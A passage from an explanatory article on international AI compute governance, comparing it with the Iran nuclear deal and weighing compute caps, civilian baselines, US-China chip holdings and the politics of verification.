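An agreed figure for civilian compute would also go out of date quickly. If civilian need grew as fast as chip sales, about 2.5-fold a year, it would almost double within nine months. The Iranian and Princeton estimates of Bushehr's needs also differed by a factor of about two. Iran's growth plan could go years without revision because reactors take years to build. Governments could tie the baseline to sales of AI services instead, but Amazon's cloud division would have failed that test in 2026.

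Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose that an expert panel regularly revise their cap on training runs. The panel would lower the cap whenever a model used less compute to match earlier performance on broad tests of ability. They concede that such tests are still imprecise and would need a wide safety margin.

The two kinds of limit would have to move in opposite directions. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a cap meant to hold ability constant has to fall by almost two thirds a year, while a baseline for civilian need has to rise 2.5-fold. No single number could serve both purposes for long. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that a fixed limit probably can't hold indefinitely and describes verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while others prepare defences.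 This is a fair reply to critics who say that caps lose their effect, but it means that an agreement would only provide time to prepare.

### Would rivals accept it?

In the 2015 nuclear deal, only Iran accepted nuclear limits, in return for sanctions relief. A compute agreement would have to bind both the United States, which has about 14 million H100-equivalents, and China, which has about 2.8 million. An equal national ceiling would either require the United States to give up most of its chips or let China expand to five times its present stock. Ceilings in proportion to present holdings would make the American lead permanent. An equal cap on training runs is easier to defend, though it would leave American companies with better existing models.

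Neither government seems close to any of these. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that their new dialogue would cover testing methods and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but did not mention compute limits. President Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Some American politicians disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

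Some critics worry that an inspection body would have a great deal of power if it knew where every large cluster was and could switch chips off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the same concern and suggests covering only large-scale work and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Advocates reply that a crisis could change governments' minds, as the Cuban missile crisis did for nuclear arms control. They also think countries might accept checks in exchange for more chips. The United States restricts chip exports to whole countries partly because it can't check how buyers use them, so reliable checks might let it sell more. This offer would have appealed more to China before Beijing began keeping out Nvidia chips that Washington was already willing to sell.
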